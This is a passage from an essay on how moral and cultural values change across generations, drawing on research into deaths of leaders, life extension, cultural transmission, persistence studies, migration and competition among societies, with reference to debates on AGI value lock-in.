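Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 leading life scientists who died while still active and compared their fields with similar fields whose leading scientists survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field. Other scientists published about 8 per cent more in it, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of them came from other fields and drew on different earlier research.

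The finding supports the paper's title more than it supports Planck's claim. The people who moved in were already scientists and had apparently held back while the star was alive, so the field changed before a new generation grew up. Few of the stars had directly controlled journals or research money. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure or to enter a field dominated by that person's circle. A star's retirement might therefore have had some of the same effect as a death.

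There is also evidence against Planck's own version. Hull, Tessner and Diamond found in 1978 that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists accepted evolution in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Fiction falls in between. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) examined 10,830 works published from 1880 to 1999. An author's year of birth better explained 54.7 per cent of the variation linked to time, and the year of publication better explained the rest. Writers did change during their careers, but much less as they got older.

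Change in science is an imperfect guide to change in morals. A biologist who enters a field after a rival dies can win over its other researchers with an experiment, but someone who challenges a moral authority has no agreed test to use. Citations also measure what researchers work on, which may differ from what they believe. The parallel is closest where a few people can decide which views are acceptable, as in a church or a ruling party. A single death there might allow others to express views they already held.

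### The deaths of rulers

Caplan's examples of the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao fit this pattern. Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping were long-standing party members who had served the rulers they later repudiated, not members of a new generation with new values. The change came within a few years, while the population was mostly the same.

Two examples can't show how often this happens. Jones and Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. Economic growth tended to change after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but they found no such effect in democracies. Growth isn't a value, but the result suggests that an autocrat's death changes how a country is run.

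A ruler's death usually leaves the regime in place, however. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), looked at 79 dictators who died in office after 1946 and found that the great majority of their regimes survived. In the Soviet Union and China, the same party went on ruling with different priorities. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice with much less change. A ruler's death gives others a chance to change course, and how far they do depends on what they want and on whether the ruler chose the successor well.

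Ending ageing could let a few dictators rule for a very long time even if, as Sandberg estimates, it would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. Suppose that 19 dictators in 20 run a 10 per cent risk each year of losing power for reasons other than age, while one in 20 is more secure and runs a 1 per cent risk. Without ageing, most would still lose power within ten years. But out of a thousand, about 18 would still be in power after a century, practically all of them from the secure group. Stalin and Mao, who both died in office after decades of rule, were probably closer to that group than to the average.

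Even a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing power is far too high for permanent rule. To have a 50 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, a dictator would need to keep that risk below about 0.07 per cent. Ending ageing might therefore let a few dictators rule for generations, but on its own it is very unlikely to make their rule permanent.

### If people lived much longer

Writers on medicine and ethics discussed the effects of fewer deaths well before the present debate about AI. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that each generation is shaped by what it lives through when young, such as an economic depression or a war, and that longer lives would slow social change by keeping older generations in charge. He also worried about countries that cannot remove a dictator and can only wait for him to die.

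The bioethicist Chris Gyngell argues more generally in *The Ethics of Human Life Extension* (2015) that very long lives could make humanity less able to evolve, both culturally and biologically. This could impede moral progress and leave people less able to adapt to new dangers. The forum post *Against immortality?* also treats the loss of generational turnover as a harm to society that must be weighed against the benefit to each person of not dying.

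Life expectancy has already risen a great deal, and values have kept changing. An American born in 1900 could expect to live about 47 years, and one born in 2018 nearly 79. Views of race, sex and religion changed greatly over that period. But much of the gain came from saving children, which does little to slow turnover among adults, and no society has yet had 150-year-olds in office. The record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that values would keep changing if adults lived much longer.

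A treatment that kept brains young might also keep old people open to new ideas, if brain ageing is what makes them less open. Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting changes of view were somewhat more common among younger adults, though the habits, friends and commitments that people accumulate could also explain this. But Edelmann and colleagues found that on more than 80 per cent of the American questions, personal change mattered less among college graduates than among other people. Something about college, or about the people who go there, seems to settle views for reasons unrelated to old age, and medicine wouldn't undo that.

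The stagnation argument also faces a moral objection. Few people would support shortening everyone's life by ten years to speed up moral progress, so it seems odd to withhold ten extra years for the same reason. Defenders of the argument can answer that killing people is worse than declining to develop a treatment. But someone who dies for lack of that treatment loses just as many years, and could fairly ask how much their death would contribute to moral progress. The survey evidence suggests that this contribution varies enormously from one value to another.

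The most practical reply is that societies can arrange turnover without death. They can limit how long people hold office, make judges and professors retire, and reserve some posts for newcomers. If leading scientists hold a field back mainly by dominating it, making them step down should help even if they live for centuries. If AI systems came to hold the most important posts, these rules would also have to cover how one model replaces another.

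Such rules work only while those in power respect them. China abolished the term limit for its president in 2018, when Xi Jinping was 64.

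## How faithfully people have passed on their values

New generations may differ from the people they replace simply because children copy their parents' values poorly. If that was the main reason values changed, AI systems that copy values exactly would remove much of the cause.

### Parents, elders and peers

In the early 1970s the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman began to model culture with mathematics borrowed from genetics. A child gets genes only from parents but can pick up a belief from anyone. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, their first models combined vertical transmission, from parents to children, with oblique transmission, from other people such as teachers. They later added horizontal transmission, between people of about the same age.

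Parents who teach their own children keep family traditions going, but they also keep families different from one another. The influence of other elders depends largely on how many of them a child hears. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, summarise Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's view that a religious community whose elders all agree tends to make its young people alike and its traditions last. A single admired teacher or celebrity, by contrast, can change many young people at once, and the next one can change them again.

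Chance also affects which values get passed on. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* sets out one of Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's models, in which each new member of a society learns from two cultural parents chosen at random. In a small society, a value can then die out just because few people happened to learn from those who held it.

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson modeled more selective learners. These learners may prefer to copy the majority, or whoever seems successful, and they find some ideas easier to learn than others. These tendencies greatly affect how much damage mistakes do.

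### A thousand years of small mistakes

If each child in a family has a 95 per cent chance of correctly learning a value from one parent, the chance that the value passes through 40 generations, or about a thousand years, without a mistake is about 13 per cent (0.95^40).

That is the chance that every generation passes on the view without a mistake. If there are only two possible views, a later mistake can restore the old one, so the chance that the last descendant agrees with the first ancestor is about 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

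The same mistakes would shrink a majority, as on the imaginary island. If everyone learned this way, a majority of 80 per cent would fall to about 60 per cent after ten generations and practically disappear after 40. People would then be evenly split on every old moral question with two sides, but hardly anyone anywhere thinks it is fine to kill a neighbour for no reason, and there is no sign that a thousand years of child-rearing have weakened that consensus.

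### How a majority corrects mistakes

The calculation assumes that each child learns from one person. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) shows what happens when children learn from several people and follow the majority.

In their example, each child watches ten adults and misjudges each one's belief a fifth of the time, a much higher error rate than the family's. The child then adopts whichever view seems most common. If all the adults agree, only about 2 per cent of the children end up with the wrong view, because roughly half of a child's ten judgements have to be wrong for that to happen.

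A majority can grow under these conditions. If 80 per cent of adults hold a view and ties are equally likely to go either way, about 87 per cent of their children will hold it, and over later generations the share will settle near 97 per cent. If each child had instead copied one adult with the same error rate, the share would have dropped to 68 per cent in one generation. In a neighbouring village where only 20 per cent hold the view, following the majority would eventually reduce that share to about 3 per cent, so the two villages could disagree indefinitely.

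The children need to watch enough people. By the same arithmetic, both villages would still move towards an even split if the children watched only three adults, but if they watched five, the majority would settle at about 85 per cent.

So imperfect copying by individuals doesn't imply that a society's values will drift. In a society that learns this way, a new value needs an advantage to spread when most people hold a different one. Henrich and Boyd find that a view can still spread if the people who hold it are twice as successful as everyone else and others prefer to copy successful people. They think such advantages are often large enough, since new practices commonly spread within decades.

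Henrich and Boyd cite many experiments in which people follow a majority, but many of these concern food choices, economic decisions and what people think they see. It is less certain that people learn their morals this way. Following the majority also corrects mistakes only if children make them independently. If all the children learn from one teacher who has misunderstood, the majority will share the teacher's mistake.

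### Mistakes that lean the same way

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that cultural transmission usually shouldn't be pictured as copying. People can't see one another's beliefs, so they work out what the other person probably thinks from behaviour and words, and fill the gaps with whatever makes sense to them. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, distinguish preservative processes, which keep what was already there, from constructive ones, which build something from it.

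Human minds are fairly similar, so people tend to fill the gaps in similar ways, and their mistakes lean towards particular ideas, which Sperber calls attractors. Henrich and Boyd give the example of farm contracts in Illinois, where simple ratios are attractors because they are easy to think about and remember. Landowners and tenants there nearly always split the crop equally or two to one in the owner's favour, although the land varies widely in quality.

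Suppose a farmer believes that the owner's fair share is 54 per cent. If everyone who learns the rule remembers it as halfway between what they heard and an equal split, the next farmer believes the share is 52 per cent, the next 51, and later ones very close to half. The equal split would survive for centuries even though nobody copied the rule accurately, because each person's memory shifts it towards half.

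Sperber concluded that attractors overwhelm any effect of choosing whom to copy. Henrich and Boyd reply that this doesn't follow when there is more than one attractor. In their model, everyone soon ends up near one of the attractors. Even a slight tendency to copy people at one of them then determines which attractor prevails. In Illinois, the attractors could explain why there are only two common contracts, while imitation of successful neighbours explains which one a community uses.

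Some moral ideas, such as returning favours or looking after one's own children, are probably attractors in this sense and would keep coming back even if parents taught them badly. Lifelong celibacy and equal concern for distant strangers are less likely to be attractors. They need careful teaching, so exact copying would matter most for values like these.

Copying mistakes can also improve a skill. In another of Henrich and Boyd's models, learners try to copy the best arrow-maker in the group. They typically do worse by α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally someone does better by accident. The average skill rises if the number of learners is greater than e raised to the power of (α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, 84 learners are enough, and fewer are needed if their results vary more.

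Mistakes in copying can improve a craft such as arrow-making because anyone can see whose arrows fly straight. Values have no comparable test, so mistakes in passing them on may produce new values without giving people a reliable way to keep the better ones.

### How much children resemble their parents

Tamariz and colleagues surveyed 1,905 students at the University of Western Australia and about 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends, updating a 1982 study by Cavalli-Sforza and others. They measured resemblance by correlation, which is 1 if the parents' answers predict the child's exactly and 0 if they don't predict them at all.

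The correlation between parents and students was 0.59 for religiosity, 0.31 for politics, 0.30 for environmentalism and only 0.08 for reading habits. The correlations for religion and politics were nearly the same in the 1982 study (0.57 and 0.32), even though it was done in a different country 40 years earlier. The correlation between friends had risen from 0.20 to 0.41 for religion and from 0.16 to 0.24 for politics. Friends may influence each other more than they used to, or students may be choosing friends who already agree with them.

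If political views passed only from parent to child, a parent-child correlation of 0.31 would fall to about 0.1 between grandparent and grandchild and 0.03 a generation later. In families where grandparents also answered, students resembled their grandparents somewhat more than this predicts. Multiplying the grandparent-parent and parent-student correlations gives 0.12 for politics and 0.34 for religiosity, but the measured correlations between grandparents and students were 0.19 and 0.43. Shared communities and genes could explain the gap, as could careless survey answers, which make each correlation look weaker than it is. Even so, family teaching alone would not preserve political differences for long.

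A low correlation doesn't show that parents have failed to pass on their values, though. If everyone in a town has the same religion, children resemble their own parents no more than anyone else's, so the correlation would be zero even if every child had copied their parents perfectly. Parent–child correlations are therefore a poor measure of how faithfully people pass on the values that nearly everyone shares, which may be the most firmly established ones.

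The results for environmentalism show how much influence comes from outside the family. Of students whose parents and friends all leaned towards it, 71 per cent did too, compared with 51 per cent if only the parents did and 54 per cent if only the friends did. Even among students whose parents and friends both leaned the other way, 38 per cent leaned towards environmentalism. The sample isn't typical, since 72 per cent of the students were women and many recruited no relatives.

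Some of the resemblance between parents and children is genetic. Studies comparing identical and non-identical twins attribute about half of the variation in several political attitudes to genes, according to *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions*. Adoptive families help separate genes from upbringing, because adoptive parents can pass on their views but not their genes. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, and found evidence of both genetic and non-genetic transmission for most of the seven attitudes studied. Upbringing therefore has some influence well into adulthood, but the raw correlation between parents' and children's attitudes overstates it.

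Children can inherit a temperament through their genes, but not a doctrine. A child born with a liking for order and tradition might become a devout Catholic in one century or a loyal communist in another. Genes also don't fix a population's average values, which could move steadily in one direction even if genes explained half of the differences among people in each generation.

### Six centuries in German towns

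Communities may preserve values longer than families can. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused the Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while people in other towns did not. Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) compared 325 towns with records of what happened then and in the twentieth century.

In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in German towns where Jews had been massacred during the Black Death as in towns without such a massacre. The Nazi Party's share of the 1928 vote was 1.5 times as high in the towns with a massacre, and after 1933 the Nazis deported a larger proportion of their Jewish residents. Economic and geographical differences between the towns didn't explain the link.

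Most of these towns were small, with few newcomers, so children would have grown up among elders who largely agreed. The towns also had reminders of the old hatred. Church sculptures and printed images mocked Jews, and passion plays blamed them for killing God. The people of Deggendorf in Bavaria celebrated the 1337 attack on the town's Jews every year until 1968. The link between medieval and modern persecution was weaker in trading towns and in those that grew quickly after 1750.

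*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) looks back even further, to societies that farmed with ploughs. A plough takes more strength to handle than a hoe, so men in these societies tended to work the fields while women worked at home. The paper finds that their descendants hold less equal views about men and women today, and that fewer of the women among them have jobs, run businesses or enter politics.

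Societies that already favoured men may have taken up the plough more readily. To account for this possibility, Alesina and colleagues used differences in whether the local soil and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing, because people's attitudes could not have caused those differences. They also studied the children of immigrants in the United States. Since these children all grew up in the same country, differences in how many of the women worked are more likely to come from what their families taught them.

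### Patterns on a map

The economist Morgan Kelly thinks many such findings could be flukes. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in almost everything, so 300 towns provide much less independent evidence than they appear to. *The standard errors of persistence* explains that two unrelated measures will often seem correlated if each tends to be similar in nearby places.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in a longer paper with the same title, showed this with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" number and a "modern" one. The two sets of numbers were unrelated, but within each set, nearby towns had similar numbers. A standard test should report a link in about 5 per cent of such cases, but it reported one in 38 per cent.

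They then took a leading result from each of 30 well-known studies and reanalysed it with methods that allow for this problem. For each result they calculated a p-value, the chance of finding a link at least that strong if there were no link. Researchers conventionally want this to be below 0.05. Only two of the 30 results met that standard. The p-value was 0.07 for the German massacres and 0.18 for the plough.

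That doesn't refute the studies, and Conley and Kelly insist that they aren't trying to. They conclude that history may matter as much as its champions believe or as little as most historians suspect, and that the available data can't show which. Evidence from immigrants' children helps rule out the effects of living in a particular place, but their parents' home countries are also geographically clustered.

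Historians have objected to the German study on other grounds. Guinnane and Hoffman argue that it contains historical and statistical errors. Joseph Francis used language models to reclassify the town records and concluded that the results were fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, reply that even with Francis's version of the data, the effects are about the same size and most remain statistically significant. Their reply does not address Kelly's criticism, which would apply even if the towns had been classified perfectly.

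Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, accepts that researchers sometimes find what they go looking for, but maintains that persistence is real and that the useful question is when it breaks down. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) describes software he co-wrote to detect the kind of false pattern that worries Kelly. The German finding seems more likely than not to reflect something real, because so many measures point the same way, but the plough finding is shakier.

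Even if both are right, they show that differences between places lasted, which can happen even when views change greatly everywhere. If support for a view falls from 60 to 15 per cent in one town and from 40 to 10 per cent in another, support in the first is still 1.5 times that in the second. The Nazi Party won only 2.6 per cent of the national vote in 1928, so most voters in both kinds of town chose another party. Attitudes to working women have changed enormously since the 1960s, both in countries that historically farmed with the plough and in those that didn't. The differences between towns may also have lasted partly because the towns' circumstances stayed much the same, rather than because people copied their elders well.

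### What writing preserved

Writing lets people learn from someone who died centuries ago without relying on everyone in between. The oldest nearly complete copy of the Book of Isaiah, found among the Dead Sea Scrolls, is about a thousand years older than the medieval manuscripts scholars had relied on until then. The texts differ in many small ways but are recognisably the same book. Forty generations of parents retelling Isaiah from memory would probably not have preserved it as well.

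People can copy accurately without writing. Brahmin priests in India passed on the Vedas by heart for many centuries, using methods of recitation that exposed mistakes. Scribes also checked their copies against other copies. These specialists corrected errors on purpose, whereas most people who learn how to behave from their neighbours have nothing to check what they learn against.

A preserved text can also disrupt a tradition. Luther and other Protestant reformers cited scripture to argue that the Church had strayed from it, and persuaded many people to abandon practices their families had followed for generations. Without old texts, reformers would have found it harder to show that anything had changed.

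Schools have a similarly mixed effect. If a thousand teachers use the same book, what their pupils learn will be far more uniform than what they would learn at home. But whoever chooses the book can change what a whole generation learns. Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin one in 1928, and within a generation most young people couldn't read the old books.

Even readers who know the script must decide what the words mean. Henrich and Boyd distinguish public representations, such as speech and behaviour, from the mental representations that people infer from them. Writing preserves only the public ones. Since 1868 the US Constitution has forbidden any state to deny a person "the equal protection of the laws". In 1896 the Supreme Court held that a state could require separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. In 1954, with the wording unchanged, it held that states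 could not run separate public schools for black and white children.

Nobody can compare a modern judge's understanding of a law with that of a legislator who died in the nineteenth century, the way a scribe can compare two copies letter by letter. Detailed notes from the legislator would help, though later judges would have to interpret those too. MacAskill's proposal to store an AGI and consult it centuries later is meant to preserve an interpreter along with the text.

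## What migration and competition among societies did to values

Even if every family passed on its values perfectly, a society's values could change when people moved in from elsewhere. But migration alone only redistributes existing values, and the more people move between societies, the more alike those societies become and the less further migration can change them.

*Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi, 2018) shows this with a model of five societies that each start with a different custom. If one person in ten moves to a randomly chosen society at every step, the gap between each society and the overall average shrinks by a tenth per step, so only about 4 per cent of it remains after 30 steps. Further migration would then change each society very little, because the people arriving would have nearly the same mix of customs as those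 already there.

If each step is a 25-year generation, 30 steps take 750 years. People have been migrating for much longer than that and societies still differ, so something must preserve the differences. Mesoudi proposes that newcomers and their children follow the local majority, like the children in Henrich and Boyd's two villages. In the model, even a weak tendency to do this is enough to keep societies different. Someone who watches five neighbours, three of whom share a custom, would adopt it 68 per cent of the time, instead of the 60 per cent expected if they copied one at random. With a tenth of people migrating at each step, about 35 per cent of the variation in customs would then lie between societies rather than within them. In the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, the share between societies is only about 8 per cent.

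Mesoudi knew of no research showing that individual migrants learn by following the majority. Following the majority also has less effect if migrants learn mostly from people like themselves.

### Newcomers and their great-grandchildren

Immigrants' values tend to move towards those of their hosts, but this can take several generations. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, used the General Social Survey to compare Americans whose ancestors came from Britain, Ireland, Germany, Italy, Poland, Scandinavia or Mexico. The survey doesn't follow families for a century, so they pieced together an artificial family line for each group. Each line starts with immigrants born in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century, continues with immigrants' children born about 25 years later, and ends with a fourth generation born after 1967.

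For each attitude, they counted the groups whose distance from the American norm had at least halved since the first generation. On questions about whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, this had happened in 33 per cent of cases by the second generation and 81 per cent by the fourth. On family life the share rose from 43 to 67 per cent, and on the roles of men and women from 43 to 64 per cent. On sexual behaviour and the role of government, the share was about 43 per cent in both generations.

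Giavazzi and colleagues suggest that people gain most from sharing their neighbours' expectations about trust, since those affect every job and purchase. Agreeing with the neighbours about premarital sex brings fewer practical benefits, and parents may care more about passing on their own view of it. Only one of the seven groups had halved its gap in trust by the second generation, but five had by the fourth, so studying only immigrants' children can be misleading.

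Seven groups is a small sample, and the survey reached few of the original immigrants. The norm was the average view of fourth-generation Americans of European descent, so the gap may have shrunk partly because established Americans adopted the newcomers' views.

In *When Do Migrants Shape Culture?*, Bazzi and Fiszbein (2025) review cases in which migrants changed their hosts' culture. They think this happens mainly when migrants hold their views strongly and have some power. Support for redistributing income is still higher in American counties that received more European immigrants between 1900 and 1930, largely because of immigrants from countries that had already introduced welfare reforms. White Southerners who moved north and west after the Civil War spread monuments to the Confederacy and new forms of racial exclusion. They had the most influence in young towns without settled institutions,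 and in places where members of the old Southern elite became mayors, judges or police officials.

### Moving towards success

Migrants usually try to move somewhere richer, safer or better governed. Boyd and Richerson think this makes migration a form of selection. If newcomers adopt the values that made a society attractive, those values gain followers without anyone fighting for them.

Suppose a rich country and a poor one each have ten million people, and 1 per cent of the poor country's remaining population moves to the rich one every year. Ignoring births and deaths, nearly four million people will have moved after 50 years. If they all adopt the rich country's values, almost 14 million people will hold those values. If none of them do, the number will still be ten million, and 28 per cent of the rich country's population will hold other values. So this kind of selection depends on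 how many migrants adopt the values of the country they move to.

In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Richerson and Boyd wrote that immigration now produces far more cultural evolution than conquest. They also cited conquerors who adopted the culture of the people they defeated, such as the Mongols in China. Archaeology Magazine's account of the essay contrasts long-lived empires such as Rome, which attracted migrants and absorbed its neighbours, with the Mongol Empire and the Soviet Union, which exploited their subjects and fell apart relatively quickly. This contrast is too simple, because Rome also conquered its neighbours and enslaved many of them.

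The anthropologist John Hawks also finds the essay's history weak. In *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?* he points out that a large, cosmopolitan society may already have most of the ideas that migrants bring. Institutions also depend on many people following the same rules, so a fairly small amount of corruption can undermine them. And Britain between 1700 and 1850 and Japan between 1860 and 1930 learned a great deal from abroad without mass immigration.

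This kind of selection also favours whatever makes a society attractive to live in, whether or not it makes the society good. A country might owe its high wages to oil, and migrants who came for the wages might still adopt its views about women.

### The people who stay behind

Migrants also change the places they leave, because they write home, visit and sometimes return. Barsbai and colleagues found in 2017 that Moldovan communities voted less for the Communists if more of their people had gone to work in Western Europe. Bertoli and Marchetta found in 2015 that Egyptian men who had worked in other Arab countries, where families were larger, had more children after their return than men who had never left. In both cases, people seem to have brought home some of the values of the places where they had worked.

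Emigration can change a society's values even if the emigrants send back no ideas. Suppose half of a district's people are individualists. If a quarter of the population leaves, and 70 per cent of those who go are individualists, individualists will make up only 43 per cent of those who stay.

*Those Who Stayed* (Knudsen 2019) argues that this happened in Scandinavia. Between 1850 and 1920, emigration took about 38 per cent of Norway's population, 26 per cent of Sweden's and nearly 15 per cent of Denmark's, mostly to the United States. Knudsen treated uncommon first names as a sign of individualism, on the theory that parents who choose them want their children to stand out. Census records and ships' passenger lists show that children from households that favoured uncommon names were more likely to emigrate later.

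Knudsen calculated from the number who left and the difference in their names that emigration reduced the share of individualists by 13.1 percentage points in Norway, 10.1 in Sweden and 3.9 in Denmark. These figures estimate the direct effect of the departures, and individualism may still have risen for other reasons. But the effect seems to have lasted. In a later version of the paper, Knudsen found that the districts with the largest estimated losses had more common names in 2015, and their residents gave less individualistic answers in surveys taken since 1981. A 2021 version, based on data for 1.5 million emigrants and ten million people who stayed, also concluded that the change lasted.

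Emigration may also have made Scandinavian districts more like one another, because the most individualistic districts lost the most individualists. This finding is less secure than the others, because the first 2019 version of the paper reports it but the introduction to the later 2019 version doesn't mention it.

Emigration doesn't necessarily make the people who stay more obedient. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2016) examines Swedish communities where severe frosts had set off early waves of emigration, and links emigration to the rise of labour unions. Workers may have gained bargaining power because they could threaten to leave for America.

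A government that wants to preserve its values might therefore benefit from letting its critics leave, but only if few others follow. East Germany had built the Berlin Wall to keep most people in, but in 1976 it refused to let the dissident singer Wolf Biermann return from a tour of the West. When thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary in 1989, their departure encouraged those at home to protest, and the regime collapsed within months.

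### Settlers who kept the old ways

The political scientist Louis Hartz argued in *The Founding of New Societies* (1964) that each European settler society was a fragment of Europe. Its founders brought only some of Europe's political views and left their opponents behind. French Canada could therefore stay close to the Catholic, feudal world its founders had known, even after the Revolution destroyed that world in France. Hartz thought the United States had begun as a liberal fragment, which would explain why it had neither an aristocracy nor a large socialist party.

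The historian David Hackett Fischer makes a similar argument in more detail in *Albion's Seed* (1989), which traces regional differences in the United States to four groups of British settlers. One group, the Scots-Irish, came from herding societies where men used violence to defend their honour. In work that Bazzi and Fiszbein describe, Pauline Grosjean found that this use of violence lasted for generations in the American South, where courts and police were weak, and faded as those institutions grew stronger. So migrants can preserve a value for a long time if they settle somewhere that rewards it.

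Settlers can also lose their old ways quickly. In the 1980s the Indonesian government moved people from different ethnic groups into new farming villages, all with the same institutions and equal plots of land. In villages with many small ethnic groups, people mixed, married across ethnic lines and increasingly spoke the national language at home. In villages with a few large groups, people kept more to their own group. Migrants seem to have more trouble keeping their traditions when there are too few of them to fill a village or neighbourhood.

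How much people care about tradition may depend on what their ancestors lived through. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) starts from the idea that customs are most useful when conditions stay the same. Farmers can safely do what their grandparents did if the climate is much the same, but may need to find something new if it has changed.

To test this, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied from one 20-year generation to the next between 500 and 1900. People whose ancestors lived through more variation now consider tradition less important. Giuliano and Nunn found the same pattern among ethnic groups within a single country, so differences between national governments are less likely to explain it.

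The evidence has since become less clear. *Understanding cultural persistence and change* (Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues, 2026) compared the original paper's descriptions of its analysis with the computer code and found major inconsistencies, some of which remain after a published correction. When the code was made to match the text, the link between climate and tradition became "more nuanced". Kelly's warning about patterns on a map may also apply here, since neighbouring peoples usually had similar climates. If the theory is still right, a long period without new technology would probably make people more attached to tradition.

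### Conquest, children and imitation

Conquest, population growth and imitation can all spread a society's values, but at very different speeds. Imitation is potentially the fastest because, as *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out, it doesn't require anyone to die or have more children.

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to examine how fast selection among groups could work. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives their estimate that about 10 per cent of clans among the island's farming peoples disappeared every 25 years. A clan could disappear without most of its members dying, because the survivors of a defeated group often joined the winners.

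Even at that rate, a custom takes a long time to spread. Suppose clans with some useful custom never disappear, while 10 per cent of the others do so every 25 years, and the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The custom would take about 1,000 years to spread from 10 per cent of clans to 90 per cent, or about 2,000 years if it only halved a clan's risk of disappearing. Soltis and his co-authors estimated that a single beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread, and concluded that selection among groups couldn't explain faster changes.

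Differences in population growth can change values somewhat faster. If people who hold a value raise 25 per cent more children than everyone else, and all those children keep it, the value will spread from 10 per cent of the population to 90 per cent in about 500 years. But if a fifth of their children abandon it, the advantage disappears.

Large states can destroy one another much more quickly. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* mentions Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lost World War II and ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies invaded. But defeating a government doesn't immediately change what its people believe. In the years after the war, American surveys in occupied Germany repeatedly found that about half of respondents thought Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out.

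Conquest also spreads values that had little to do with the victory. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs with the help of steel weapons, smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies, and then made Mexico Catholic. Sometimes the winners have only recently adopted the values they impose. Britain was a leading slave-trading nation in the eighteenth century, but a long campaign at home persuaded Parliament to ban the trade in 1807. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil soon suppressed its own trade.

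A threat can be enough to make a country copy its rivals. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Within 40 years it had also introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and a written constitution. Its leaders copied selectively, taking many ideas for the constitution from Prussia partly because the Prussian model kept power with the monarch. Rivals can also influence a country's values by being better off. Forethought cites Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

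Countries also copy one another when nothing threatens them. The Netherlands legalised same-sex marriage in 2001, and more than 30 countries have since done the same, although the change had given the Dutch no obvious military or economic advantage.

These examples support one of the doubts about selection in cultural evolution that *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* attributes to the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Sterelny says people learn from many sources and combine what they learn, so a custom doesn't pass down a clear line of descent the way a gene does. A country may copy a rival's army but reject its religion. Competition can therefore change much of how a society is organised without replacing all its values.

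### Whether rivalry keeps societies different

All of these processes can reduce the variety that competition depends on. Conquest removes societies, and imitation makes the survivors more alike. Hanson thinks competition now does too little to guide values, partly because few cultures remain.

Frequent extinctions of local groups might even slow cultural change. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* simulates small groups like those of the Old Stone Age. When groups died out more often, the whole population had less cultural variety and its customs changed more slowly. The effect was the same as if people had copied one another with fewer mistakes, presumably because many new customs disappeared with the groups that invented them. The model covers only customs that don't affect a group's survival, so it leaves out any benefit from better customs replacing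 worse ones.

European history suggests that rivalry can also protect variety. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited enormously because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. The economic historian Joel Mokyr explains in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that political division helped people with unpopular ideas, because a writer in trouble with one ruler could often move to another's territory or publish there. While Galileo was under house arrest near Florence, a printer in Leiden published his last great book. John Locke fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683 and wrote some of his most important work there. In Mokyr's account, division helped because scholars across Europe still read one another's books and exchanged letters, so an idea that one government banned could reach readers elsewhere.

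Many of the same rulers tried to make everyone at home follow one religion. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let most German princes choose whether their territory would be Catholic or Lutheran, and allowed subjects who disagreed to leave. Well over 100,000 Protestants fled France after Louis XIV outlawed their religion in 1685. Europe stayed varied partly because dissenters could move, but their departures made the countries they left more uniform, much as emigration did in Scandinavia.

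Europe is also only one case. India was divided among rival states for long periods too, so division alone can't explain what happened in Europe. European rivalry also eliminated most of the competitors. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted roughly 500 independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The survivors stayed independent because none could defeat all the others, though Napoleon and Hitler came close.

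Rivalry therefore seems to protect variety only until one society wins, and even before then the rivals may gradually copy one another. New values have to come from other sources, such as argument, isolation or mistakes in teaching the young. If competition ended, people could still come up with new values, but a society that rejected them would no longer risk falling behind a neighbour that accepted them.

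### What AI would do to migration

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case for lasting stability, but it says very little about migration. Forethought's list of what has destabilised governments omits migration. The paper comes closest to the subject when it suggests that a dominant institution could stop others from leaving its territory to settle in space. The argument about migration is the least developed part of the claim that AI would remove all four forces.

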